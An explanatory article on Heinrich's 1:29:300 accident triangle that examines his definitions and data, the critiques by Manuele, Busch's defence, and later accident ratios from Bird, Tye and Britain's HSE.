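# Heinrich's law: do minor incidents predict major accidents?

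## What Heinrich's law says

Heinrich's law is a rule of thumb in workplace safety that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause no injury. Herbert William Heinrich (1886–1962), an American insurance engineer, published the figures in 1931. Safety trainers usually draw them as a triangle or pyramid, with the one major injury at the tip and the 300 harmless accidents along the base, so the law is also called the accident triangle or accident pyramid.

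Many people in industry concluded from the drawing that a company can predict its worst accidents by counting its minor ones, and can help prevent the worst by reducing the number of minor ones. Safety specialists have debated that conclusion for decades, and the same reasoning has since spread to automated cars and AI systems.

From 1925 to 1956 Heinrich was assistant superintendent of the Engineering and Inspection Division at the Travelers Insurance Company in Hartford, Connecticut. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich (1929) reminded an audience of actuaries that insurers had two reasons to prevent accidents: their duty to policyholders and the better profits they made while premium rates were falling. He complained that their statistics were of little use for preventing accidents. Suppose a worker removed the guard from a lathe's gears, against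 instructions, and got hurt. Insurers classified the injury under metal-working machines, then lathes, then gears, so an engineer trying to prevent another one could not learn from the statistics why it had happened.

In the same paper, Heinrich insisted on distinguishing the cause, the accident and the injury. For example, a worker does something unsafe (the cause), collides with a fixed object (the accident) and breaks an arm (the injury). The law depends on this distinction because the same collision can end in a broken arm, a bruise or no injury, which makes the collisions that injure no one worth studying.

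Two years later, Heinrich's *Industrial accident prevention* (1931) brought the ratio to a wide readership. According to SAFTENG's *Book review*, the core of the book came from a handful of articles he wrote between 1926 and 1929. Three more editions followed in his lifetime, in 1941, 1950 and 1959.

### The estimate and its terms

Fred Manuele, a safety consultant and probably the law's best-known critic, quotes the first edition of Heinrich's book in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Of every 330 accidents, Heinrich wrote, one ends in "a major or lost-time case", 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause no injury. He called the figures an estimate and doesn't seem to have thought of them as a law. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a blogger's close reading of the second edition, points out that Heinrich thought probably nobody would ever know the exact number of no-injury accidents, and that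 he used a ratio of 1:82:2553 elsewhere in the same book.

His three classes have definitions, which Manuele found to be nearly identical in every edition:

- A major injury is any case that goes to an insurance carrier or to the state compensation commissioner.
- A minor injury is a scratch, bruise or cut of the sort that needs only first aid.
- A no-injury accident is an unplanned movement of a person, object, ray or substance that could well have hurt someone or damaged property. Heinrich's examples include slips, falls and flying objects.

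The first definition is surprisingly broad. Heinrich added that most major injuries are not deaths, fractures or dismemberments, and that some cause no lost working time. Few firms in the late 1920s had medical facilities on site, so the insurer typically paid even when a worker only needed a doctor. Manuele concludes that anything beyond first aid counted as major, so a cut that needed three stitches would belong at the top of the triangle.

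Many later users have read "major" as "fatal" or something close to it, which is much narrower than Heinrich's meaning. In *Introduction*, which opens a recent book on safety, Gesinger defines the one major injury as "a fatality or permanently life-altering event". Manuele describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 injuries with days away from work in a single year. The director took this as confirmation of the law, since 1:30 is close to 1:29. But all 31 cases are major by Heinrich's definitions, so the director was comparing major injuries with each other instead of with minor ones. Under the law, 31 major injuries would correspond to 899 first-aid injuries and 9,300 no-injury accidents, and the director checked neither number.

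Taken literally, the fatal reading also gives absurd results. A large factory that treats 290 scratches and bruises in its first-aid room each year would have to expect ten deaths. So any test of the triangle has to start with which incidents the tester counted in each layer. ISHN's *The safety triangle* describes a study of US mines in which the triangle held under some definitions of severity and failed under others.

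### Four claims in one triangle

People who defend or attack Heinrich's law are often talking about different things. At least four claims go under the name:

- The ratio claim: accidents of different severity occur in a stable proportion.
- The common-cause claim: minor and major accidents have the same causes.
- The prediction claim: a workplace or period with more minor incidents will have more major accidents.
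- The prevention claim: reducing minor incidents reduces major accidents in proportion.

*Preventing Industrial Accidents* (Busch, 2021), a book-length reappraisal of Heinrich, divides interpretations of the triangle in much the same way. It discusses fixed ratios, proportional reduction and prediction separately, and adds two further discussions, one of the triangle as a performance measure and one of the triangle as an argument for a target of zero.

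The ratio claim can be true even when the other three claims are false. In a hypothetical industry with two employers, a packing plant has 280 minor injuries and 1 major injury a year, nearly all from knives, and a roofing firm has 10 minor injuries and 9 major ones, nearly all from falls. Together they have 290 minor and 10 major injuries, which matches Heinrich's ratio of 29 to 1. If these totals repeat every year, the ratio claim is true of the industry, but the other three are not. The minor injuries come mostly from knives and the major ones mostly from falls, so their causes differ. The packing plant has 28 times as many minor injuries as the roofing firm but a ninth as many major ones, so anyone who used minor injuries to find the more dangerous employer would pick the wrong one. And if cut-resistant gloves halve both minor and major injuries at the packing plant, the industry's minor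 injuries fall by 48% but its major injuries fall by only 5%.

The common-cause claim can also hold where the ratio claim fails. Workers on two roofing crews fall because nobody has put up guardrails. One crew works on bungalows and the other on ten-storey blocks. The cause is the same, but a far larger share of the second crew's falls will be fatal.

People most easily confuse prediction with prevention. Suppose badly run sites have more cuts and more deaths because careless management causes both. An insurer could then use the number of cuts to rank sites roughly by deaths. But a manager who handed out gloves would reduce the cuts without changing the carelessness or the deaths. Prevention can also work where prediction fails. Guardrails at the roofing firm would prevent both minor and fatal falls, as the prevention claim requires, even though comparing the firm's minor injuries with the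 packing plant's gives the wrong prediction.

Much of this depends on whether the incidents belong to one hazard class, a group of events with the same source of danger and so a similar chance of severe harm. Heinrich came closer to this condition from the second edition onwards by writing of "similar" accidents. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* treats that word as the key to the whole idea, because a reader who keeps it in mind is unlikely to expect that reducing slips and trips will prevent refinery explosions.

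Heinrich proposed the ratio as an estimate. He also claimed that minor and major accidents share causes, writing that the main causes of no-injury accidents are "in average cases, identical" with those of major injuries. All four editions also contain his view that minor injuries hold "the most valuable clues to accident causes". This last claim is more modest than it may look, since it only requires the causes of minor and major injuries to overlap. Minor injuries are also far more numerous, and many of them happen early enough for someone to act.

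On prediction he was looser. Manuele quotes a line from the third edition according to which an unsafe act occurs "several hundred times before a serious injury results". An average is no countdown, though. If every accident had an independent 1-in-330 chance of ending in a major injury, the probability of at least one major injury among the first 100 accidents would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{329}{330}\right)^{100} \approx 0.26,$$

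and the probability of getting through all 330 without one would be about 0.37. So even a perfectly accurate ratio gives no assurance that the warnings come first.

The claim that preventing small incidents cuts serious ones proportionally owes more to Heinrich's successors than to Heinrich. The safety writers Frank Bird and George Germain, who had their own pyramid with different numbers, argued that a company which reports, investigates and prevents its small incidents will shrink the whole pyramid proportionally. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, credits their book with the pyramid that safety professionals now recognise most widely.

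### How the law entered practice

Heinrich's ideas have spread mostly second-hand. His book has been out of print for decades, and Busch observes that few of the people who argue about it have read it. Academic citations of the book have still risen, from an average of fewer than five a year between 1970 and 1999 to 170 in 2019, by Busch's count in Scopus, a database of scholarly literature. Some of that rise may just reflect the growth of safety publishing.

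Companies used the triangle mainly as a reason to set targets for injury rates. Michael Taubitz, global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, recalls in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the triangle was "a huge barrier" when he and his colleagues tried to persuade senior management to look at deaths separately. He says the industry widely believed that cutting minor injuries almost to zero would somehow eliminate fatalities.

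The usual yardstick in the United States is the recordable injury rate, or TRIR. It covers the injuries that US rules require an employer to record, which broadly means those that need more than first aid:

$$\text{TRIR} = \frac{\text{recordable injuries} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

The 200,000 hours represent a year's work by 100 full-time employees. If a firm's 500 employees work a million hours and have 15 recordable injuries, its rate is 3.0. Dividing by hours corrects for exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have happened. For a road, exposure would be miles driven. Without this correction, a large safe firm could look worse than a small dangerous one just because its employees work more hours.

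Comparing a rate with a count can mislead. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that the US recordable rate fell from 8.5 in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while deaths at work reached an eight-year high of 5,190. The number of deaths rises when more people work, and an eight-year high doesn't show how 2016 compares with 1993. Some companies now also calculate a rate for the worst cases by dividing fatal and serious injuries by hours worked, according to ISHN's *Accidents just happen*. Safety specialists call these cases SIFs (serious injuries and fatalities), meaning injuries that kill, threaten life or permanently change it.

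Manuele suggests that a recordable injury is more or less what Heinrich meant by a major one, so the recordable rate is an odd measure of the triangle's lower layers. A manager who tracks recordable injuries to prevent deaths is relying on a relation between recordable injuries and deaths, both of which fall within Heinrich's top layer. Heinrich's ratio doesn't quantify that relation.

The law also reached the shop floor through behaviour-based safety, in which observers watch people at work, pick out unsafe habits and try to change them. Safety+Health traces this approach to Heinrich, who blamed 88% of accidents on unsafe acts, and *Who Was HW Heinrich, What Did He Do* (2016) says the same of the "zero harm" programmes that consultancies sell. Behaviour programmes fitted naturally at the bottom of the triangle. A 2003 pyramid from the oil company ConocoPhillips, which Rebbitt reproduces,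 runs from 1 fatality through 30 lost-workday cases, 300 recordable injuries and an estimated 3,000 near misses down to an estimated 300,000 "at-risk behaviors". Heinrich would have counted nearly everything in the top three layers as a major injury, so the pyramid resembles his triangle mostly in shape.

The third route is near-miss reporting, in which staff tell their employer about events that could have caused harm but did not. Its advocates often justify it with the ratio. In *Incident Reporting*, a set of university teaching slides, Johnson answers "Why Bother?" with Heinrich's 300, 29 and 1, which he calls contentious but good as "ball-park figures". The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* illustrates the idea with a trip hazard that nobody removes. Many people stumble over it unhurt, a few bruise themselves or sprain something, and eventually one person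 falls and breaks a limb. The reasoning is sound within that one class of hazard, because clearing the obstacle after the first stumble would prevent the broken limb.

Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality* notes that "near miss" has no official definition. Heinrich's no-injury accident is an early version of the concept. The Open University course, however, describes his non-injury accidents as ones that damage plant, equipment or materials, and mentions other triangles that put near misses in a further layer below. A spanner that drops from a scaffold and breaks nothing would count among Heinrich's 300 no-injury accidents but would not meet the course's definition.

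Severity potential is how bad an event could credibly have been, whatever its actual outcome. A spanner that lands beside someone's head and a stumble on a carpet both hurt nobody, but only the spanner could easily have killed. A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to a serious accident, and it need not involve a close call. A gas alarm that staff have switched off is a precursor even on a day when no gas leaks. A plain tally of near misses gives the stumble and the spanner equal weight and may leave out the alarm.

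## Heinrich's data and Manuele's objections

The two famous sets of figures in Heinrich's book come from different studies. In the larger study, he reviewed 75,000 accident records and concluded that unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents, unsafe mechanical or physical conditions cause 10%, and the remaining 2% could not have been prevented. The 1:29:300 ratio came from the other study, which he wrote far less about. Popular accounts often merge the two, so the triangle seems to be based on 75,000 cases. The Open University instead attributes the ratio to Heinrich's work with "around 1500 organisations", a number that appears in none of the passages Manuele quotes from the four editions. *Occupational Safety and Workmens Compensation* (2021) correctly connects the 75,000 cases with the 88% figure.

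Manuele has argued against both sets of figures in a short book in 2002, in his 2011 article, and in the longer second edition of the book, *Heinrich Revisited* (2014). He looked for Heinrich's files and couldn't find them. He also asked Dan Petersen, who wrote a fifth edition of Heinrich's book with Nestor Roos in 1980, after Heinrich's death. Petersen told him they had only the earlier editions to work from. So people can examine only what Heinrich published, and much of the dispute is about a few sentences.

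Because the files are lost, nobody can check how Heinrich sampled or what he counted. His figures could still be correct, but they can be trusted only as far as other people's later counts support them. Judith Erickson, a safety consultant, told Safety+Health that calling his work "research" is "questionable".

### The 75,000 cases and the 88%

Heinrich took 12,000 cases at random from closed insurance claims, which covered many industries and a wide area. The other 63,000 came from records that plant owners kept. He attributed each accident to either a person's unsafe act or an unsafe mechanical condition. From the second edition onwards, he stated that he never attributed an accident to both.

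Manuele objects first to the records. When he helped clients set up computerised incident analysis, he found that insurance claim reports rarely had a space for causes. Investigation reports by supervisors and company teams were not much better. He has examined more than 1,700 of them and judged the causal information inadequate in about 80%. These reports were written decades after Heinrich's study, so they are only indirect evidence about the 1920s. But Heinrich had made much the same complaint in his 1929 paper for actuaries, where he wrote that no code then in use by insurers or states dealt with actual causes. His own sample of claims came from the insurance industry, so he or his colleagues must have inferred the causes from paperwork that other people had written for other purposes. Manuele could not find out how they did it.

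The single-cause rule is a more serious problem. Heinrich's 1929 paper describes a lathe operator who removed a guard against instructions and got hurt. Heinrich insisted that the cause was disregard of instructions. But the lathe was also running with exposed gears, a mechanical condition, and a guard that stopped the machine when removed would have prevented the injury. Heinrich's rule allowed only one of these causes to count. He also advised investigators to stop at "the first proximate and most easily prevented cause". Reminding a worker of the rules usually looks easier than redesigning a lathe, so this advice probably pushed doubtful cases towards the 88%.

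Pennsylvania's accident statistics show how much the rule mattered. Manuele quotes a National Safety Council manual on 91,773 injury cases that the state recorded in 1953. Hazardous conditions contributed to 92% of the nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts to 93%. The two shares add up to far more than 100%, so at least

$$92\% + 93\% - 100\% = 85\%$$

of the nonfatal injuries must have involved both. For the fatal injuries, with shares of 94% and 97%, the minimum is 91%. If Heinrich's cases were anything like Pennsylvania's, he had to choose between two real causes nearly every time, and the split of 88 to 10 mostly records his choices.

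The Pennsylvania figures also call for caution. By 1960 both shares were above 98%, perhaps only because the form had a box for each kind of cause and people filled in both. The figures are therefore weak evidence about what causes accidents, although they strongly suggest that the causes people report depend on the form.

Heinrich's 88% was within the usual range for its time. According to a Delft University of Technology poster on safety science from 1910 to 1930, writers often blamed workers for 75–90% of accidents, although some pointed to faster production, monotonous work and long hours. *Occupational Safety and Workmens Compensation* dates the rise of behavioural theories from Heinrich's 1931 study, after two decades in which engineers and a focus on the physical workplace had dominated the safety movement. Heinrich may mainly have put a precise number on an existing opinion.

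Manuele thinks the 88% has done more harm than any of Heinrich's other ideas, because companies that believe it try to correct workers instead of the system they work in. In *How to Improve Results* (2018), he writes that he was himself "a devoted advocate" of Heinrich's principles into the 1960s. Companies then commonly responded to back injuries by training workers to lift safely, and analyses showed that the training made no measurable difference. On site visits, he found that the jobs often required people to handle excessive loads. Krause, a prominent figure in behaviour-based safety, also changed his mind. His first book, in 1990, put the behavioural share of incidents at 80–90%, but by 2005 he considered the division between behaviour and equipment unhelpful and possibly harmful.

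Manuele's case against the 88% figure is convincing, but it doesn't refute the triangle, because accidents could occur in the ratio 1:29:300 whatever caused them. The two ideas are connected mainly in practice, since a manager could use the triangle to decide which events to count and the 88% figure to decide whom to correct.

### The study behind the triangle

Heinrich called his chart of the ratio the foundation of a major injury. The estimate is probably older than the book, since Travelers had already published a separate work by him titled *The foundation of a major injury* (1929). The first three editions contain almost nothing about how he arrived at the estimate. He mentioned "a most interesting and absorbing study" and added that readers could imagine the difficulties, since there were few data on minor injuries and even fewer on accidents without injury. In the fourth edition (1959),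 he referred instead to "a study of over 5,000 cases".

Manuele distrusts a sample size that first appears 28 years after the result. He also does the arithmetic. If the 5,000 cases were accidents in the stated ratio, then

$$5{,}000 \times \tfrac{300}{330} \approx 4{,}545$$

of them injured nobody, and files on such accidents would have been a rarity unless someone had set up a special study. In his 2018 article he found it "impossible to conceive" of ordinary reporting in which ten reports out of eleven concern events that hurt no one. He concludes that the database behind the ratio never existed.

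The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on what Heinrich meant by a case. He may have started from 5,000 injuries and asked people how often the same thing had happened before without hurting anyone. At his ratio, 5,000 injuries would correspond to about 50,000 harmless accidents, but he would not have needed files on them because the number would have come from people's memories. Nothing Manuele quotes shows whether Heinrich worked this way. Either way, the 300 is the least reliable of the three numbers, which fits Heinrich's description of it as an estimate.

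The sample is also too small to support the precision that people later read into the ratio. At a rate of 1 in 330, 5,000 accidents would include about 15 major injuries. With a count that low, random variation alone gives a 95% range of roughly 8 to 25, so the true rate could have been anywhere between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 200, even if Heinrich had recorded every accident perfectly.

While the three numbers stayed the same for 28 years, Heinrich kept changing his description of what they counted. Manuele traced the wording through the editions:

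| Edition | The 330 accidents | The study behind the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | "all have the same cause" | "most interesting and absorbing" |
| 1941 | "similar" and "of the same kind" | unchanged |
| 1950 | "of the same kind and involving the same person" | unchanged |
| 1959 | unchanged | "over 5,000 cases" |

Heinrich did not explain the changes or report any new data. That matters because a ratio for all of a factory's accidents can differ greatly from the ratio for any one kind. Suppose a workshop has 1,000 trips, of which one causes a major injury, and 20 falls from ladders, of which two do. Overall, 3 of the 1,020 accidents cause a major injury, or 1 in 340, close to Heinrich's figure. But the rate is 1 in 1,000 for trips and 1 in 10 for ladder falls. If Heinrich had calculated his ratio from a mix like this, he would have had to recalculate it when he added "of the same kind"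 ten years later.

Manuele thinks it "challenges credulity" that 330 accidents should all have the same cause, as the first edition's wording implies. This is credible if Heinrich selected the accidents by cause, for instance by taking only slips on one wet floor. But a group selected that way cannot be evidence that minor and major accidents in general share causes. Heinrich also made that general claim, so it needs other support.

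The words "involving the same person" are the hardest to reconcile with a real study. Someone who had the same kind of accident once a week would need more than six years to reach 330, and 5,000 cases would cover only about 15 such people. The phrase makes more sense as an illustration of odds than as a report of observations. It would then mean that if one person keeps having the same accident, about one in 330 will be serious.

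Carsten Busch, Heinrich's most thorough defender, reviewed Manuele's 2002 book years before publishing his own reappraisal of Heinrich. In that review, *Discussing Heinrich, Part 3* (2011), he found Heinrich's revisions unsurprising, since it would have been strange for a textbook not to change over 30 years. That is a fair answer for most of the book, but Manuele's objection stands here because Heinrich revised the description of a study he had already finished.

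Manuele himself has sometimes confused the editions. In 2018 he quoted the sentence about 330 accidents as coming from the 1959 edition, but his 2011 article assigns that wording to the 1931 edition. It lacks "similar", "of the same kind" and "the same person". The slip is small, but it leaves out the condition that the accidents must be similar, and Busch's main complaint about the 2002 book was that Manuele had overlooked this condition.

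### The tenth floor and other objections

One of Manuele's objections uses the example of a construction worker who rides a hoist to the tenth floor, backs into an unguarded floor opening within minutes and falls to his death. According to Heinrich's ratio, he had a 300 in 330 chance, or 10 in 11, of escaping unhurt.

This objection refutes the later editions if we take them literally, because falls from the tenth floor are accidents of the same kind, and far fewer than ten in eleven of them end without injury. The objection is much weaker against the ratio as an average over all kinds of accident, since that average can include a few kinds that nearly always kill.

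Heinrich could also have replied that the accident began earlier, with a careless step or stumble near the opening. Most such stumbles probably end harmlessly, and they would fit his definition of a no-injury accident. But if an analyst can start the accident at either the stumble or the fall, the ratio depends on that choice and could take almost any value. The example also shows the limits of counting incidents. The worker had been on the floor for only minutes, so he had no history of close calls there for anyone to report, but an inspector could have seen the hole.

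Manuele is less successful in objecting to Heinrich's remark that an unsafe act happens several hundred times before a serious injury. In the fourth edition, Heinrich added that research, if anyone could do it, might show 500 to 1,000 unsafe acts or exposures to mechanical hazards before even one of the 300 narrow escapes. Manuele calls this illogical because all those acts would take place before a single accident. But Heinrich had always distinguished the cause from the accident, and a worker can walk under a suspended load 500 times before anything falls.

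Manuele could have pointed out that the two statements contradict each other. At 500 to 1,000 unsafe acts per accident and 330 accidents per major injury, there would be 165,000 to 330,000 unsafe acts per major injury, hundreds of times more than "several hundred". The phrase "if it were practicable" also shows that Heinrich had no data for this extra layer.

Manuele's most important objection is that, in his experience, many serious injuries are "singular and unique events" with several interacting causes, and that companies' records rarely show similar earlier incidents. If he is right, counts of minor incidents will not predict many of the worst accidents, whatever the true ratio is.

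Manuele's evidence is his own reading of investigation reports, more than 1,700 by 2011 and more than 1,900 by 2018. His other arguments weaken this evidence. He rejects Heinrich's database because companies hardly ever kept files on no-injury incidents. If they didn't, the records would contain few forerunners of a serious accident even where there had been hundreds. He also found most of the reports inadequate on causes, which makes it hard to tell whether two incidents had the same one. So the absence of similar incidents in the files can't establish that serious accidents come without warning.

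One of Manuele's own cases points the other way. A plant produced a colourless, odourless and highly toxic gas in an enclosed area. The gas detection and alarm system was old and deteriorating. An auditor recommended replacing it, but management refused and then cut the maintenance staff by a third, leaving them unable to keep up with the frequent calls for repairs. A procedure required employees to test for gas before going in, but supervisors let them skip the test. Eventually the detectors and alarms failed, gas built up, and an employee who had not tested for it went in and died.

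Manuele uses the case to show that the employee's unsafe act was only one of several causes, and not the principal one. He is right. An investigator who followed Heinrich's advice could have stopped at the missed test and retrained everyone, while the alarms kept failing. But there were warning signs before the death. The repair calls were frequent, and employees had apparently gone in without testing before and come out unharmed. Those entries look much like Heinrich's no-injury accidents, or at least like the unsafe acts that he placed before them. However, the plant may have had no minor gas injuries for a safety manager to count, since the gas either did nothing or killed.

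Manuele also asks whether the ratio leads companies to focus on frequent, less significant incidents and overlook chances to prevent grave ones. He supports this with insurance trends, in which smaller claims had fallen fastest. The objection doesn't depend on the missing files, since an accurate ratio could distract a company just as much. It is partly a criticism of the people who used the triangle, but Heinrich gave them some encouragement by writing that the most valuable clues to accident causes lay in the minor injuries.

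### Busch's defence

Busch defends Heinrich mainly by explaining what Heinrich meant. His 2021 book draws on original papers and biographical material that few of Heinrich's critics had seen. A review of the book in the Australian magazine OHS Professional (2021) quotes his summary of the ratios. Busch takes 1:29:300 to mean that near accidents outnumber accidents and that most major injuries have precursors, which people can act on to prevent accidents earlier, before anyone gets hurt. The exact numbers hardly matter to him. In the 2011 review, he had wondered why Manuele was so "obsessed" with them, since safety professionals are not accountants.

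This makes Heinrich easier to defend, but it also gives up most of what made the triangle persuasive. Few people would dispute that near accidents are more common than accidents. The claim that most major injuries have usable precursors is much stronger, and Manuele comes close to denying it when he calls many serious injuries singular. Heinrich's study can't show which of them is right, and if its figures are only a memorable way to illustrate his claim, they aren't evidence for it.

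Manuele also had good reason to take the numbers seriously. Heinrich subtitled his book *A Scientific Approach* and opened the passage on the ratio with the words "Analysis proves". Busch replies that readers should ask what these words meant to Heinrich at the time. *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, Busch's master's thesis (2019), tries to reconstruct why it made sense to Heinrich to call his approach scientific and to concentrate on direct causes. His audience may be part of the explanation. In an article for SAFTENG, Busch describes *Industrial accident prevention* as primarily a management book, whose core chapters address senior managers. A simple ratio would have suited those readers. This context is a reason to judge Heinrich more kindly, but not to rely on the 1:29:300 ratio.

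Busch has a stronger case when he accuses critics of attributing things to Heinrich that they can't substantiate. His thesis is about "new view" safety writers, who treat human error as a symptom of trouble in the wider system. He argues that they rarely show Heinrich the curiosity they recommend showing a worker who has made a mistake, and that having him as a villain was useful to their new movement.

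In 2018 Manuele claimed Heinrich wrote that reducing the frequency of incidents would bring an equivalent reduction in serious injuries. He had already listed this idea in 2011 as one of two myths found in all four editions of Heinrich's book, although later in the same article he described it as something that educators taught and practitioners came to believe based on the ratio. None of the passages he quotes from Heinrich in that article contains this claim. Manuele therefore refutes a belief about prevention that was widespread in industry, but he has not shown that it was Heinrich's.

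In his 2011 review, Busch says "Amen" to Manuele's view that people who blame accidents mainly on unsafe acts do the world a disservice. He thinks Heinrich's 88% figure might even be correct for direct causes, depending on the definitions, but that this would hardly matter because real safety work should deal with the underlying causes. In his 2021 book, he gives the figure a milder meaning, that almost every accident has a human component.

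Heinrich's books support both the milder and the harsher reading. In one passage he placed the initiative and "chief burden" of accident prevention on the employer, and OHS Professional's reviewer notes that he often saw unsafe acts as a failure of management. In another, which Manuele quotes, he called "man failure" the heart of the problem and concluded that methods of control must target it. Even on the milder reading, a human component is no reason to start with the worker, because Pennsylvania's figures suggest that almost every accident has a physical component as well.

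Busch also complained that the 2002 book ignored the fifth edition, which he thought had already corrected several of the faults Manuele listed. That may be true, but Petersen and Roos had no access to Heinrich's data, so they could not supply the missing evidence even if they improved his advice.

### Similar accidents and high energy

According to Busch, Manuele's worst mistake was to compare dissimilar accidents when he argued that minor and serious accidents have different causes. Busch understands Heinrich's claim to be about similar accidents, such as an electric shock that someone survives and one that kills.

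Manuele concedes something close to this near the end of his 2011 article. In a list of what he regards as current knowledge, he repeats that the data on frequent incidents rarely reflect the causes of rare and severe ones, but he adds an exception. Accidents that happen often "may be predictors of severity potential if a high energy source was present", and he gives powered mobile equipment and electrical contacts as examples. If a forklift keeps clipping the storage racks, that is a warning that it could one day crush someone, even if it has only damaged paint so far.

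Manuele offers no data for the exception and words it cautiously, with "may", but it considerably narrows his disagreement with Busch. Both accept that frequent, harmless events can be warning signs of a serious one when they belong to the right hazard class. Busch thinks this is what Heinrich meant all along, whereas Manuele considers it an exception to a false rule.

Manuele's condition is also better than Heinrich's. A thousand paper cuts are accidents "of the same kind" and may well involve the same person, so they meet the wording of the third edition. But they don't predict a death, because a sheet of paper doesn't carry enough energy to kill anyone. For frequent events to predict a major accident, they must be similar to it and must also have been capable of ending much worse than they did.

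## Later accident ratios and why they differ

Nobody can check Heinrich's files, so the ratio claim needs support from other counts. Several researchers and the British government have published such counts since the 1960s. Severe injuries are rarer than mild ones in all of them, but how much rarer varies widely.

### Bird's 600 near misses

The best-known successor to Heinrich's ratio is Frank Bird's 1:10:30:600, the ratio of major injuries to minor injuries, incidents that damaged property, and near misses. Bird became director of engineering services at the Insurance Company of North America in 1968 and led an analysis of 1,753,498 accidents reported by 297 companies. According to ISHN's *Do you investigate property damage*, these companies employed 1.75 million people, who worked more than three billion hours during the period he studied.

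Heinrich's ratio has 29 minor injuries for each major one and Bird's has 10, even though both men used "minor" for injuries that needed only first aid.

It is easy to assume that the 600 also came out of the 1.75 million reports. It probably didn't. Bird and his co-author George Germain explained that they drew on incidents "reported and discussed", some of them during 4,000 hours of confidential interviews that trained supervisors carried out. Some arithmetic suggests that the interviews supplied most of the near misses. If the reports had covered all four layers in Bird's proportions, they would have included

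$$\frac{1{,}753{,}498}{1+10+30+600} \approx 2{,}700$$

major injuries, or about 0.2 per 200,000 hours worked. If they covered only injuries and property damage, the divisor is 41, which gives about 43,000 major injuries, or 2.9 per 200,000 hours. The US recordable rate, which covers roughly the same injuries, was still 8.5 in 1993. Even 2.9 looks low beside that, and 0.2 is hard to believe for American industry in the 1960s.

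The huge sample supports the 10 and the 30 much better than the 600. If each interview took half an hour, the supervisors spoke to about 8,000 people, fewer than 1 in 200 of the workforce. Asking people in confidence was a sensible way to learn about events that nobody writes down, but people forget close calls, and some would rather not describe theirs to a supervisor. According to ISHN, the true number is probably much larger than 600.

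### The British counts

Two British ratios followed in the 1970s. Rebbitt reports that Fletcher (1972) studied 50 plants of one multinational company and found 19 minor injuries and 175 damage incidents or near misses for each major injury. The other ratio, 1:3:50:80:400, came from incident reports at 2,000 enterprises and is usually attributed to Tye and Pearson, although Rebbitt credits Tye alone. The 3 are minor injuries, the 50 are first-aid cases, the 80 are damage incidents, and the 400 are events that caused neither injury nor damage.

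The 1 at the top of James Tye's ratio must include serious injuries as well as deaths, although Rebbitt's table lists it as a death. According to figures from a parliamentary debate, repeated in a Commercial Motor article from Tye's time as director-general of the British Safety Council, industrial accidents injured 850 people a day and killed 12 a week. That is roughly 350 to 500 injuries per death, depending on whether the daily figure applies to five days a week or seven. Tye's ratio has only 53 injuries below the top, and most of those are first-aid cases, which the parliamentary figure probably left out.

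The later British figures do have deaths at the top. They come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which needed injury totals to estimate what accidents cost the country. HSE's *The cost to Britain of workplace accidents and work-related ill health* (1999) updated an earlier estimate for 1990 to the year 1995/96. The accident counts from both exercises, as Rebbitt reproduces them, appear here with the other ratios:

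| Count | Where the data came from | Ratio, from most to least severe |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, 1969 | 297 companies, plus interviews | 1 major injury, 10 minor injuries, 30 damage incidents, 600 near misses |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 50 plants of one company | 1 major injury, 19 minor injuries, 175 damage incidents or near misses |
| Tye and Pearson, 1975 | 2,000 enterprises | 1 serious case, 3 minor injuries, 50 first-aid cases, 80 damage incidents, 400 other events |
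| HSE, 1990 | national labour survey | 1 death, 280 major injuries, 1,320 injuries with more than three days off, 1,975 lesser injuries |
| HSE, 1995/96 | national labour survey | 1 death, 207 major injuries, 1,402 injuries with more than three days off, 2,754 lesser injuries |

People who have died can't answer a survey, so HSE must have taken its count of deaths from another source, presumably employers' reports. The top layer of its pyramid therefore comes from a different kind of count than the three layers below it.

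The two HSE rows are the table's fairest test of whether the ratio is stable, because the same agency used the same categories for the same country. For each major injury there were 12 less severe ones in 1990 and 20 in 1995/96. Rebbitt concludes that the ratios are shifting and may not be constant.

The ratio of major injuries to deaths in official reports changed even faster. A written answer in Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament, lists both counts by year. Between 1992–93 and 1994–95, deaths among employees fell from 276 to 191, a larger drop than chance would normally produce. Major injuries would also have fallen by about a third if the ratio had been stable, but they rose slightly, from 16,938 to 17,041. Major injuries per death therefore rose from 61 to 89.

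### How the labels change

Some of the disagreement between the counts comes only from different definitions. HSE's major injuries were mostly injuries such as fractures and amputations, whereas Heinrich's included any case that went to the insurer. HSE's lowest layer includes people who took up to three days off work, many of whom Heinrich would have put in his top layer, so it makes no sense to compare Heinrich's 29 with HSE's 207 or 2,754.

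Even a single ratio can change its meaning as people repeat it. These are four versions of Bird's:

| Version | 1 | 10 | 30 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISHN | major injury | minor injuries | property damage | near misses |
| Rebbitt's drawing | major injury | minor injuries | near misses | incidents (near hits) |
| Bracco and Ivaldi | major injury | minor injuries | near misses | unsafe acts |
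| SHP Online | fatality | serious injuries | minor accidents | near misses |

The third version comes from *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (Bracco and Ivaldi, 2023), a paper on how pictures of accidents shape people's thinking. Most unsafe acts don't lead to an accident, whereas Bird's near misses were events that had already gone wrong, so there is no reason to expect 600 of each.

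The fourth version, from the trade publication SHP Online, applies each number in Bird's ratio to a more severe outcome. Bird's study had one major injury for every ten first-aid cases, while this version has one death for every ten serious injuries. HSE's figure for 1995/96 was 207 major injuries per death, so a safety manager who relied on the SHP Online version would overestimate deaths by a factor of about 20.

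Governments also change definitions. Fidderman explains in *The price of poor practice* that in the year to April 2013, the reporting threshold for British employers rose from injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days to those that kept someone off for more than seven. Someone who returned five days after spraining an ankle was no longer counted. The reported pyramid became narrower although nothing had changed at work, and Fidderman says the switch prevents an accurate comparison with earlier years.

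He also notes that the official figures leave out most road transport injuries, and that more deaths occur on the road than at the workplace. If HSE included them, the number of deaths at the top of the pyramid would more than double. The lower layers would grow too, but probably by a smaller factor, because a road crash is far more likely to kill than a slip in a warehouse.

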